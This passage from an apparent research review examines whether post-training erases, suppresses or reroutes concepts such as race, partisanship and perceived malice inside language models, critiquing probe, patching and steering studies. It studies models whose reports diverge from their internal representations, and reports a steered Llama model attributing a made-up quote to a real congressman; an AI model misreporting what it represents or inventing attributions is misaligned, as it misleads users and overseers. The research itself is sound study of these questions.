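| The same, with the instruction about colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the post-trained model, "black" and "white" in an ambiguous prompt scored almost exactly the same as when the prompt called them colours. Names scored strongly towards race, so the model still has the concept of race. Sun and colleagues infer that it doesn't apply the concept when the context is ambiguous. They suggest that the safety training against racial stereotypes then doesn't take effect, so the stereotype appears in the model's output.

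The comparison with the base model is much weaker. Sun and colleagues read its score of −0.022 as a sign that it represents race and colour about equally. But the base model's scores are close to zero in every row, even for DeShawn and Jake. On implicit prompts, names and explicit colours differ by 0.534 in the post-trained model and by only 0.016 in the base model. The base model probably can distinguish a man's name from a colour but is bad at answering the question, so its scores are weak evidence about its activations.

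The problem arises because each model interprets its own activations, so a difference in scores can come from how the models interpret activations as well as from what the activations contain. A more open-ended test in the same study, in which each model described its activations in words, has this problem too. The post-trained model gave 74% fewer descriptions involving race than the base model on implicit prompts, but it also gave 60% fewer on explicit prompts. A model trained to be careful about race may mention it less often, whatever the activation contains.

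Using one reader for both models would be better. The post-trained model could probably interpret both sets, given how well Du and colleagues' transplants from the base model worked. Researchers could also train a new probe on each model to tell racial from non-racial uses of "black" and "white", then apply it to the ambiguous prompts.

### Adding the missing concept

If the post-trained model already represented race in the ambiguous prompts and only kept it out of the answer, adding race to its activations should make little difference. Sun and colleagues stored the 8B model's activations at "black" and "white" while it read "Race: black and white", then substituted them at the same words in the implicit prompts. The share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and for weapons from 90% to 57.5%. The substitution worked best in early layers, such as 5 to 14 of the model's 32, and did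 little or nothing after layer 18.

This supports the idea that the concept was missing, but the substitution may instead have scrambled the two words, so that the model answered at random. Random answers would score 50%, the same as an unbiased model, so any disruption in the early layers could look like a reduction in bias. A useful control would be to substitute activations from "Color: black and white". If those lowered the score as much, the drop would not depend on the concept of race.

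The researchers also fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples that use "black" and "white" as racial terms, which lowered the share of biased answers to 42.4%. But many of the training answers went beyond explaining what the words mean. One described how Black and White employees experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. The model may have learned to bring up discrimination whenever it sees the two words, which would lower that share even if the model already recognised race before the fine-tuning.

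The large drop in explicit bias was in the 70B model, but the patching and interventions used the 8B model. After post-training, the 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. If recognising race were enough to trigger an effective safeguard, we would expect the 8B model to give fewer biased answers to these prompts. Its patching score for them was only 0.005, so perhaps it doesn't fully recognise race there either. Still, nobody has shown that the proposed mechanism explains the 70B model's behaviour.

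If this account is right, a before-and-after test could easily misclassify what happened. With only ambiguous prompts, probes might find race in the base model but not in the post-trained one, and researchers would naturally conclude that training had erased it. The results with names show that this conclusion would be wrong, since the post-trained model still represents race in some contexts. It would also be wrong to call this suppression, because when the model doesn't represent race, it isn't withholding it. To claim that training erased a concept, researchers would have to look for it in contexts that clearly call for it.

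### Do other models behave the same way?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, repeated the behavioural comparison with preference training alone. They applied DPO to the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, using human judgements about which answers are less harmful, and tested the models every 100 steps on stereotypes about race, gender, age and disability. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, as Sun and colleagues had found, but implicit bias stayed within a fixed range instead of rising as it had in their study. The rise may depend on a larger model or another stage of post-training, or it may have come from the base model's erratic answers.

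Zhao and colleagues also tested six large post-trained models and describe their implicit bias as strong. That is true for gender and occupation, where the models made the stereotypical choice 73% to 100% of the time. For race, which the test indicated with names, they did so only 27% to 46% of the time. A model that always picked one White and one Black name but otherwise guessed would score 50%. Like Sun and colleagues' result for names, these figures are little evidence that models associate Black people with negative words when race is unambiguous.

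Ambiguity may also explain a result about reasoning. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave word-association tests to newer models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Reasoning made almost no difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B.

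Across the models, reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, and the smallest on skin tone, where the choices were "light" and "dark". Apsel and Jones point out that "light" and "dark" have common meanings unrelated to people, whereas "black" and "white" next to words about guilt clearly suggest a stereotype. This fits Sun and colleagues' account if reasoning gives a model another chance to recognise that a question is about race. Reasoning also left non-social associations intact, such as the link between "cause" and bad things, so it doesn't weaken associations in general. But Apsel and Jones had no access to the models' activations, so they can't rule out that a model recognises race from the start and uses its reasoning to correct the answer.

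In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction inside three small post-trained models that separates users who sound like experts from users who sound like beginners. Steering the models towards "expert" made their answers more complex. When users mentioned their race or gender, the reading along this direction shifted, but the complexity of the answers barely changed. They call this a latent bias that behavioural tests miss.

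A hidden judgement of this kind would be closer to suppression than to a missing concept. But the shifts don't follow a consistent stereotype. For example, Gemma-2-9B had high expertise readings for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. According to the caption to the main results, race and gender differences were not significant, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusions. The study also didn't include base models, so it can't show whether post-training hid anything.

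### A partisan direction

Party politics allows a more direct test of whether a model uses what it represents, because researchers can shift its activations towards one party and read the text it generates. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a probe at each layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18 of 32, the probe scored a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. When asked directly, the model named the correct party for only 64.4% of the tweets. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets contain no hint of a party, but the model seems to represent more about partisanship than its answers show.

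*The Neutral Mask* uses the same direction to compare the model with its base version. Tam gave both models 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences such as "The Heritage Foundation promotes", and scored each activation along that direction, with higher scores meaning more Republican.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
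| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The text changed as well. The base model completed the highest-scoring prompt, about the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, in the foundation's own voice. It continued the lowest-scoring prompt, about the American Civil Liberties Union, with "we", as though a staff member were writing. The post-trained model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

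The range shrank more than fourfold, but that figure depends heavily on the Heritage Foundation prompt, whose score is almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times that of the post-trained model, so the compression isn't due to the outlier.

It is less clear that the shrinkage was in partisanship. Tam learned the direction only from the post-trained model, and concedes that the base model's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic without a probe trained on the base model. Post-training can change directions considerably. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that post-training reoriented directions linked to following hints in a prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, and strengthened them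 three- to fivefold.

Even in the post-trained model, the scores reflect more than party. They average 0.169, compared with 0.080 for Republican tweets, even though the answers were balanced. Tam traces about two-thirds of this offset to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. The largest remaining part comes from a feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal wording, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. So the direction partly measures style, and post-training makes a model's style more uniform.

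The prompt format could also produce compression. The post-trained model started a new reply, as a chatbot does, while the base model continued the sentence. Tam doesn't specify the format or the token at which the activations were recorded. If the post-trained model received each prompt in a chat template and the activations were recorded at the last token, all 84 of its readings came from the same token, while the base model's came from different words. The post-trained model's scores would then vary less even if both models had the same knowledge of politics.

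### Features that stay at zero

Tam next broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of at most 64 features from a learned dictionary of 32,768. Five of these features responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or support for progressive laws. Some of the five were active in the base model on some of the 84 prompts, but all five were at zero in the post-trained model on every prompt.

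Tam emphasises that the features were at zero, not merely weaker. But this type of autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets all others to zero, so a feature that ranks 65th looks the same as one that is absent. The features had also not disappeared from the post-trained model, since the earlier study found them there. Tam had identified them by the tweets that activated them most, and they seem to respond when the model reads a partisan tweet but not when it is about to answer a general policy question. This resembles the result for race, where the concept appeared with names but not in an ambiguous word list.

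The labels may not fit the base model very well either. In that model, the feature labeled as social justice also activated on prompts about a healthy breakfast, saving for retirement and buying a car.

### Is the path to the output severed?

Tam's strongest claim is that post-training cuts the causal path from the partisan direction to the text. To test it, Tam added single features to the activations at layer 18 while each model responded to 12 prompts. With the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke", while the post-trained model described them neutrally. With the progressive feature, the base model called them a moral imperative, while the post-trained model stayed informative but now mentioned historical and systemic barriers. Tam acknowledges this subtle change of framing, which shouldn't have occurred if the path were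 completely cut.

The partisan score moved by the same amount in both models. This had to happen whatever the models had learned, because adding a fixed vector always changes the score along a fixed direction by the same amount. Tam nevertheless takes the shift as evidence that the representation still responds.

These pushes were also fairly small. At the highest strength, the two political features moved the partisan score by 1.46 and 1.28, while the full partisan direction moved it by 12. Tam included the full direction as a control but reports only its effect on the score, not the text the models wrote, which would have been the most direct test of the claim.

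Tam had already run such a test on the post-trained model in an earlier study, pushing the activations at layer 18 along the full direction by 15 to 30% of their size while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be more equitable and effective when pushed left, but when pushed right it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the words to a real Republican congressman, apparently without any source. Its answers to questions about cars and home energy did not change.

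The effect wasn't always in the expected direction. When pushed to the right, the model called enlarging the Supreme Court "a power grab by Trump", and it opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was pushed. Even so, the pushes could not have changed its answers so systematically if post-training had cut the connection. *The Neutral Mask* itself cites these results to argue that the model's neutrality is fragile, which fits poorly with the claim that the connection is gone.

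The two experiments differ in steering strength and in whether they moved one feature or the whole direction. The format may differ as well, because in the earlier study the post-trained model continued the unfinished sentences, as a base model would. The model may be much easier to steer when it isn't writing a chatbot's reply.

An ordinary prompt can also reconnect a model's political associations with its associations of good and bad. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave the same post-trained Llama model a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They scored 9,493 common words along a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction, both recomputed for each instruction. Without an instruction, the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.02). With the liberal instruction, words that scored as more liberal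 also tended to score as better (0.75), and with the conservative instruction, more conservative words did (0.79).

This reorganisation resembles differences between liberal and conservative language. The researchers trained simple word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, and measured how the relations among 33 such directions differed between the two sides. These differences correlated at 0.67 with those between the Llama model's two personas. Seven other post-trained models changed in similar ways.

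The new relations also affect the model's judgements. Kozlowski and colleagues found that steering the model along one direction, such as soft–hard, changed how it rated words on others, such as good–bad. Where a persona brought two directions closer together, steering along one had a larger effect on ratings along the other, with a correlation of 0.69. So the post-trained model keeps detailed knowledge of how the parties see the world and uses it when a prompt calls for it. The researchers didn't test the base model, so they can't show how much post-training changed this.

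Their results also complicate the use of a single fixed probe. They trained probes for moral acceptability without a persona, then applied them to controversial actions that conservatives tend to accept. The median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative persona, depending on the type of probe. Since the probes and statements were the same under both personas, a change in a fixed probe's reading can come from the perspective the model has adopted, not only from a change in what it knows.

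### Rescaled or rerouted?

The smaller spread of scores and Tam's earlier steering results both fit rescaling. If the information had been rerouted, steering it should have barely affected what the model writes. The persona results also suggest that the path from this information to the output still works.

But rescaling can't be the whole explanation. If later layers had fully made up for the smaller signal, the post-trained model would still write partisan completions, and a push of a given size would affect it more than it would affect the base model. Instead, its completions became balanced and it resisted the single-feature pushes. Post-training seems to have suppressed the partisan information's influence on ordinary replies rather than cut it off, since a strong enough push or a suitable persona can restore that influence.

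The model's neutrality also depends on how the question is asked. Tam argues that other studies find a left-wing lean in language models because they force the model to agree or disagree, whereas open-ended prompts let it present both sides. Kozlowski and colleagues also found that, without a persona, the post-trained Llama model tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. If Tam is right, the balanced replies could come largely from a learned way of answering open-ended questions, and partisan information could still affect the answer when the model has to agree or disagree.

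Researchers could settle much of this by giving the base and post-trained models the same plain text, training a separate partisan probe on each, and swapping the partisan part of the activation between the Heritage Foundation and ACLU prompts. If the swap changed the slant of only the base model's text, that would be good evidence of rerouting. If it changed the slant of both models' text, the post-trained model's balanced replies would need another explanation.

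## When a model names no malice, is it holding back?

Tam's probe distinguished Republican tweets from Democratic ones better than the model's own answers did. But a probe score and an answer are on different scales, so comparing them can't show how much the model withheld. Wu and Shi solved this by converting both to a single scale. Gemma 4 12B almost never mentioned spite in the first section's story about an insurance employee, and they used the shared scale to test whether it infers spite but leaves it out.

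### A doctor reports a colleague

Their main story comes from Brotzeller, Van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025), in *Motive Attributions Shape Judgments of Whistleblowers’ Moral Characters*. Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. He either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, to the authorities or to a national newspaper. Participants rated 12 statements about Bauer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with three statements for each of four motives:

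- duty, such as wanting to do the right thing
- concern for others, such as wanting to help them
- self-interest, such as wanting to gain an advantage
- intent to harm, such as wanting to humiliate others

One group of 125 people read the story as a recent event on their own team, and another group of 742 read it as something they had heard about later.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models the same questions, having them answer as invented people similar to the real participants in age, gender and student status. The models ranked Bauer's moral character across the four endings much as people did, but disagreed with them about his motives. The table shows average ratings when he goes to the newspaper, the ending in which people see the most intent to harm.

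| | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.08 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.61 | 4.79 | 2.16 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o | 5.78 | 4.79 | 2.12 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.90 | 5.12 | 2.28 | 2.18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.51 | 5.16 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.89 | 3.04 | 2.32 | 2.63 |

People didn't rate Bauer as caring more about others when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, but every model did, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

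Wu and Shi found a similar pattern in Gemma 4 12B and in four Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four Claude models rated him higher than people did on concern for others and lower on self-interest and intent to harm. Anthropic supported Wu through a research programme but had no role in the study. Gemma's ratings of intent to harm were 0.47 to 0.97 points below people's, depending on the ending. But when Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including the favourable ones, duty and concern for others.

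### One scale for the probe and the rating

The researchers gave Gemma one statement at a time and recorded the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 just before it would have written a digit. Its rating is the average of those digits, weighted by probability. For example, if the model gives 1 a probability of 60%, 2 a probability of 30% and 3 a probability of 10%, its rating is 1.5. The researchers also recorded the residual stream at the same token position and applied a linear probe for the motive in question.

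To train the probes, the researchers wrote short texts about 70 everyday events unrelated to medical fraud. In one, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs has a dog, which the lease forbids. The four versions of each event differ only in the reason given. Tom believes in following rules, worries about the dog being alone all day, hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. Three volunteers judged the motives, and 98% of their judgements matched the intended motive. For intent to harm, the researchers added versions that explicitly denied the motive, so that the probe couldn't rely on words such as "trouble".

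They used only layers where the probe passed certain checks. On events it hadn't seen in training, the probe had to score a text with the motive higher than one without it at least 80% of the time. Adding an irrelevant sentence, saying that Bauer acted on a Tuesday afternoon, had to leave the score almost unchanged. For intent to harm, a sentence denying the motive also had to keep the score low. The layers that passed ranged from 27 to 45 of the model's 48 for both self-interest and intent to harm.

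Each motive has an opposite on the scale. Duty is paired with intent to harm, and concern for others with self-interest. The researchers converted every probe score and every rating with the same formula:

$$\frac{\text{reading} - \text{mean for the opposite motive}}{\text{mean for the stated motive} - \text{mean for the opposite motive}}.$$

The means come from the everyday texts. A result of 1 matches texts that state the motive, and a result of 0 matches texts that state its opposite.

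Suppose the probe for intent to harm scores texts that state duty at −3 on average and texts that state intent to harm at 5. If Bauer's story scores 1, the internal reading is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5. Suppose also that the model rates the same two kinds of text 1.5 and 4.0 on average. The table shows what three possible ratings of Bauer would mean.

| Rating of Bauer | On the shared scale | Rating minus probe | Meaning |
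|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.2 | −0.3 | Suppression: the model reports less than it represents |
| 2.75 | 0.5 | 0 | The model reports what it represents |
| 3.50 | 0.8 | +0.3 | Amplification: the model reports more than it represents |

### Little malice to hide, and extra virtue

Wu and Shi preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans for two studies. The first covered intent to harm, and the second covered all four motives. In the second, they used the endings in which Bauer goes to the compliance department or the authorities to decide between the hypotheses.

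| Motive | Bauer reports to | Probe | Rating | Rating minus probe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Compliance | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| Self-interest | Authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.20 to 0.15 |
| Intent to harm | Compliance | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.12 to 0.06 |
| Intent to harm | Authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| Duty | Compliance | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 | 0.28 to 0.70 |
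| Duty | Authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Concern for others | Compliance | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 | 0.58 to 0.97 |
| Concern for others | Authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 | 0.49 to 0.87 |

The probe's readings for intent to harm were close to those for texts about duty, so the model represented little malice that it could have left out of its ratings. When Bauer went to the newspaper, the reading rose to 0.53 and the model's rating rose to 0.46. The researchers conclude that the model's low ratings of self-interest and intent to harm reflect what it represents, while its high ratings of duty and concern for others exceed it.

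The second conclusion depends on how well the probes detect motives that the model has to infer. The duty rating was above 1, so the model rated duty higher for Bauer than for people whose texts state that motive, even though his story never does. That could be exaggeration, but reporting fraud is also a weightier duty than telling a landlord about a dog. The probes were trained on stated motives and may respond less to inferred ones. When the researchers added a sentence stating that Bauer acted out of professional duty, the probe's reading rose to between 0.84 and 0.92.

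When Bauer kept quiet, the model's duty rating was 0.37 below the probe's reading, so the model doesn't simply add duty to every rating. Its duty ratings exaggerate the difference between reporting and keeping quiet, because they are higher than the probe's readings for reporting and lower for keeping quiet.

Preregistration also adds less here than usual. The researchers developed the measurement in a pilot run, registered the second study, and repeated the run with 200 new invented respondents for each ending. But the model processes a given prompt the same way every time, and changing the respondents' details hardly affected the results, which were within 0.02 of the pilot's. So the repeat was hardly an independent test, although registration did prevent changes to the analysis.

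### Would the probes have noticed?

A low probe reading is evidence that the model didn't infer a motive only if the probe would have detected the motive otherwise. To test this, the researchers added one sentence to the story that hinted at a motive without stating it. The table shows the average change in the reading across the three endings in which Bauer reports the fraud, using a version of the scale with different opposites.

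| Added sentence | Motive it suggests | Change in probe | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer has a grudge against Schmitt | Intent to harm | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| They are competing for a position | Self-interest | +0.03 | +0.50 |
| Bauer's own patients are at risk | Concern for others | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Checking the billing is Bauer's job | Duty | +0.16 | +0.08 |

The probe for intent to harm passed this test. It also gave higher readings to the everyday events when the background contained a reason for resentment, such as Tom's argument with the tenant, even without the sentence about his motive.

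The probe for self-interest does much worse. The rivalry raised the model's rating by half the length of the scale but barely changed the probe's reading. Even when the story stated that Bauer hoped to advance his career, the probe's reading reached only 0.57 to 0.68, while the rating rose to at least 1.13. If this probe generally reads too low, the comparison could miss cases where the model represents more self-interest than it reports. The near-zero differences for self-interest are therefore much weaker evidence against suppression than they seem.

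### How much suppression could remain?

The estimates for intent to harm, −0.12 and −0.15, lie at the very bottom of their intervals. The researchers calculated the intervals by refitting the probe 10,000 times, each time on 70 events drawn at random from their collection, with repeats allowed. Almost all the refitted probes gave a higher value than the original. The draws contained only about 44 different events on average, so the refitted probes were trained on less varied data, which may have shifted their readings.

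A standard alternative method treats such a shift as bias and reflects the interval around the estimate. It gives intervals of −0.30 to −0.12 for the compliance department and −0.36 to −0.15 for the authorities, neither of which includes zero. It isn't clear which method is better here, and switching after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of preregistration. But the evidence against slight suppression is weaker than it appears from the published intervals. The difference in these two endings was also negative, between −0.08 and −0.20, with all three opposite motives the researchers tried.

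Suppression of this size would lower the ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 6. That could explain much of the gap between Gemma and people, but probably not all of it.

The shared scale also can't detect suppression that affects every text equally. Suppose the model halves all its ratings of malice, including those for people who openly want to cause harm. The distance between the two reference points also halves, so the formula gives the same result. The model may in fact under-report malice. When the story said that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the probe read at least 0.90 in every ending, but the model's rating was only 0.52 in at least one. The study defines such a gap as suppression, and here the story states the motive outright. The best evidence against suppression in the original story is therefore the probe's low reading, which doesn't depend on how the model uses the rating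 scale.

A further problem is where the researchers took the readings. In *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026), eight models rated their own states, such as how happy or interested they were, during conversations. Asking for a rating shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. Where ratings and probe scores were clearly related, probe scores explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when taken after the question, but only 2.0% when taken before it. Martorell and Bianchi warn that a probe at the start of the answer may partly detect the rating the model is about to give.

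The same could be true of Gemma. Wu and Shi trained their probe for intent to harm on activations recorded just before the model rated texts for that intent. Texts that stated the motive got higher ratings, so a probe that detected only that the model was about to write a high number would have done well in training. Such a probe would find nothing if the model inferred malice while reading the story but no longer represented it just before answering. The probes can't be detecting only the number, because their readings for duty differ so much from the model's ratings. Still, it would be useful to take readings at the end of the story, before the question appears, although these would also show nothing if the model infers motives only when asked.

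### Malice appears when there is a reason for it

The researchers also returned to the story about the insurance employee, which 201 people had explained in their own words for Brotzeller and colleagues. Gemma completed a sentence about why the employee acted that way. One version added a sentence that gave him a grudge against his colleagues, and another added a sentence about moving an armchair. The table shows how many answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

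| What the employee does | People | Gemma | Gemma, armchair | Gemma, grudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Reports internally | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Tells the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Tells a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

Part of the gap between people and the model may arise because the researchers kept only the first sentence of each completion, while people could write as much as they liked. But the effect of the grudge is far too large for this difference to matter. The model has the concept of malice and will attribute it to a whistleblower in writing.

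This rules out a blanket ban on accusing whistleblowers of malice, but not a narrower habit. If raters penalise accusations only when a story doesn't support them, the model could suspect malice in the original story but learn to mention it only when it has a reason. The text alone can't show whether the model does this or doesn't suspect malice without a reason. The probe can, because an unstated suspicion should have raised the reading for the original story about Bauer. But the researchers used the probe only on the doctor's story and the ratings, so applying its result to the insurance story assumes that the model treats both stories the same way.

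The free-text answers give little support to the idea that the model exaggerates duty. People mentioned duty in 72% to 74% of their answers when the employee reported internally or to the regulator, while Gemma mentioned it in only 35%. Gemma's choice among the kinder motives was also unstable. The sentence about the armchair raised the share of its answers mentioning duty from 35% to 72% when the employee reported internally, and lowered it from 35% to 9% when he went to the regulator. The model may therefore exaggerate duty only on rating scales.

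### Pushing the ratings towards malice

If post-training had taught Gemma never to agree that a whistleblower is malicious, a stronger signal for malice in its activations shouldn't change the rating much. To test this, the researchers took the average activation for texts that state intent to harm, subtracted the average for texts that state duty, and added a multiple of the difference to layer 33 just before the answer. Gemma's average rating of intent to harm matched people's when the multiple was 0.88. Its ratings for the four endings also came fairly close to people's, which didn't happen when the researchers steered the other motives.

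So nothing at the output stops the model from reporting malice. But the experiment doesn't reveal a hidden suspicion, because the researchers supplied the signal. They also had to add almost the whole difference between a text about duty and a text about malice, far more than the model should have needed if it was already close to suspecting Bauer.

The steering used a different direction from the one the probe reads. In an earlier experiment, moving activations along the probe's direction by up to five times the distance between the two kinds of text hardly changed the rating, and larger moves stopped the model from answering with a digit. The steering therefore shows that the ratings depend on some pattern related to malice, but not that they depend on the information the probe detects.

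The same steering also affected motives other than intent to harm. It brought the rating of self-interest almost to the human level, from 0.89 points below it to 0.06 below. Wu and Shi take this to mean that steering acts on whether a motive is good or bad, not on the particular motive. But a simple shift from good to bad should have lowered the rating of concern for others, which was already too high, and that rating rose from 0.53 to 0.78 points above the human level.

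Duty was much harder to steer. Pushing the model away from duty had little effect on its duty rating up to 0.8 times the difference, and then the rating fell steeply. By the time the duty rating matched people's, the rating of concern for others was 0.81 points too low. The researchers can't say where in the model the extra duty comes from.

### Did the base model see more malice?

Intent to harm seems largely absent from the post-trained model's interpretation of Bauer, but there is no sign that post-training erased the inference. If it had, the base model should show a higher reading for the same story, but its readings, between −0.40 and −0.31, were no higher than the post-trained model's. The grudge results also show that the post-trained model can still infer intent to harm when the story gives it a reason. As with race in ambiguous prompts, a concept can be missing in one context and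 present in another.

The comparison is weak, though. The first preregistration included a test of whether post-training widened the gap between what the model represents and what it reports. That test failed because the base model barely used the rating scale. Its average ratings for texts with opposite motives were only 0.45 to 0.50 points apart, compared with 2.32 to 2.71 points in the post-trained model. Only two of the base model's layers passed the checks for intent to harm, and none passed for self-interest or concern for others.

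The base model's prompt may also have made it more charitable. The researchers put four example ratings before the story to show the format. One example gave a 2, meaning "disagree", to the statement that a neighbour had lent his ladder to annoy a family. This shows the model a malicious explanation for a good deed being rejected, which is close to what the experiment was meant to measure.

Other evidence suggests that post-training makes models' answers generally kinder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to survey questions with those of real respondents. In the Qwen2.5 family, post-training moved the answers towards the kinder options at four of the five sizes tested. But the questions covered many attitudes besides how people judge each other's motives. Across a wider set of post-trained models,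 the bias was clearest for socially approved answers and for avoiding harm. On questions about interpreting others' behaviour charitably, the models differed only slightly from people, and several were less charitable. We can't tell from these results whether a base model would have suspected Dr Bauer.
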